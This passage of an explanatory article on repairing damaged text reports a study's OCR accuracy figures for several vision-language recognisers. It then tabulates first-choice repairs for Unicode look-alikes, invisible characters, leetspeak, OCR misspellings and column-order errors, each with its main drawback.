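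A newer kind of recogniser isn't always better, though. The same study cut the pages into blocks and gave them to two small general-purpose vision-language models. Qwen3-VL reached an average character accuracy of 47.8% and MiniCPM-V only 9.4%. On poor scans, MiniCPM-V added so much text that its CER was about 254%. The way the researchers cut up the pages probably caused some of the errors, because EasyOCR's accuracy also fell, from 85.4% with Docling to 52.1% with the blocks.

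Vision-language recognisers can also swap names or invent text, so important details still need checking. If two recognisers disagree about a name or an amount, a person can check that part of the page. This takes much less time than proofreading the whole document, but it will miss errors that both recognisers make.

### Choosing a repair

The table lists a reasonable first choice for each kind of damage, together with its main drawback.

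| Damage | Repair to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode look-alikes | A table that changes only letters from the wrong script | Can alter foreign words and scientific symbols |
| Invisible characters | Deletion, with exceptions for languages that need them | Can damage languages such as Persian |
| Leetspeak | Dictionary and context, applied to strings that mix letters with digits or symbols | Can alter real codes, and misses words made only of digits |
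| Many misspelled OCR words, with no scan available | A strong language model, with a check of every change | Can add fluent errors or leave out text |
| A few OCR errors in otherwise good text | Marking doubtful words without changing them | Leaves the errors in place, and misses most real-word errors |
| Misread names, dates and amounts | Checking the page image | Takes time, and a new recogniser can make new errors |
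| Columns read in the wrong order | A recogniser with better layout analysis; without the scan, a corrector trained on column errors | A corrector may rearrange text that was in the right order |
| Similar errors in a steady stream of documents | Training the model on clean and simulated damaged text | Requires a model that the user can train, and recovers only part of the loss |
| Varied misspellings, when choosing or building a new model | A byte-level model | Longer input, and no information about the shapes of letters |
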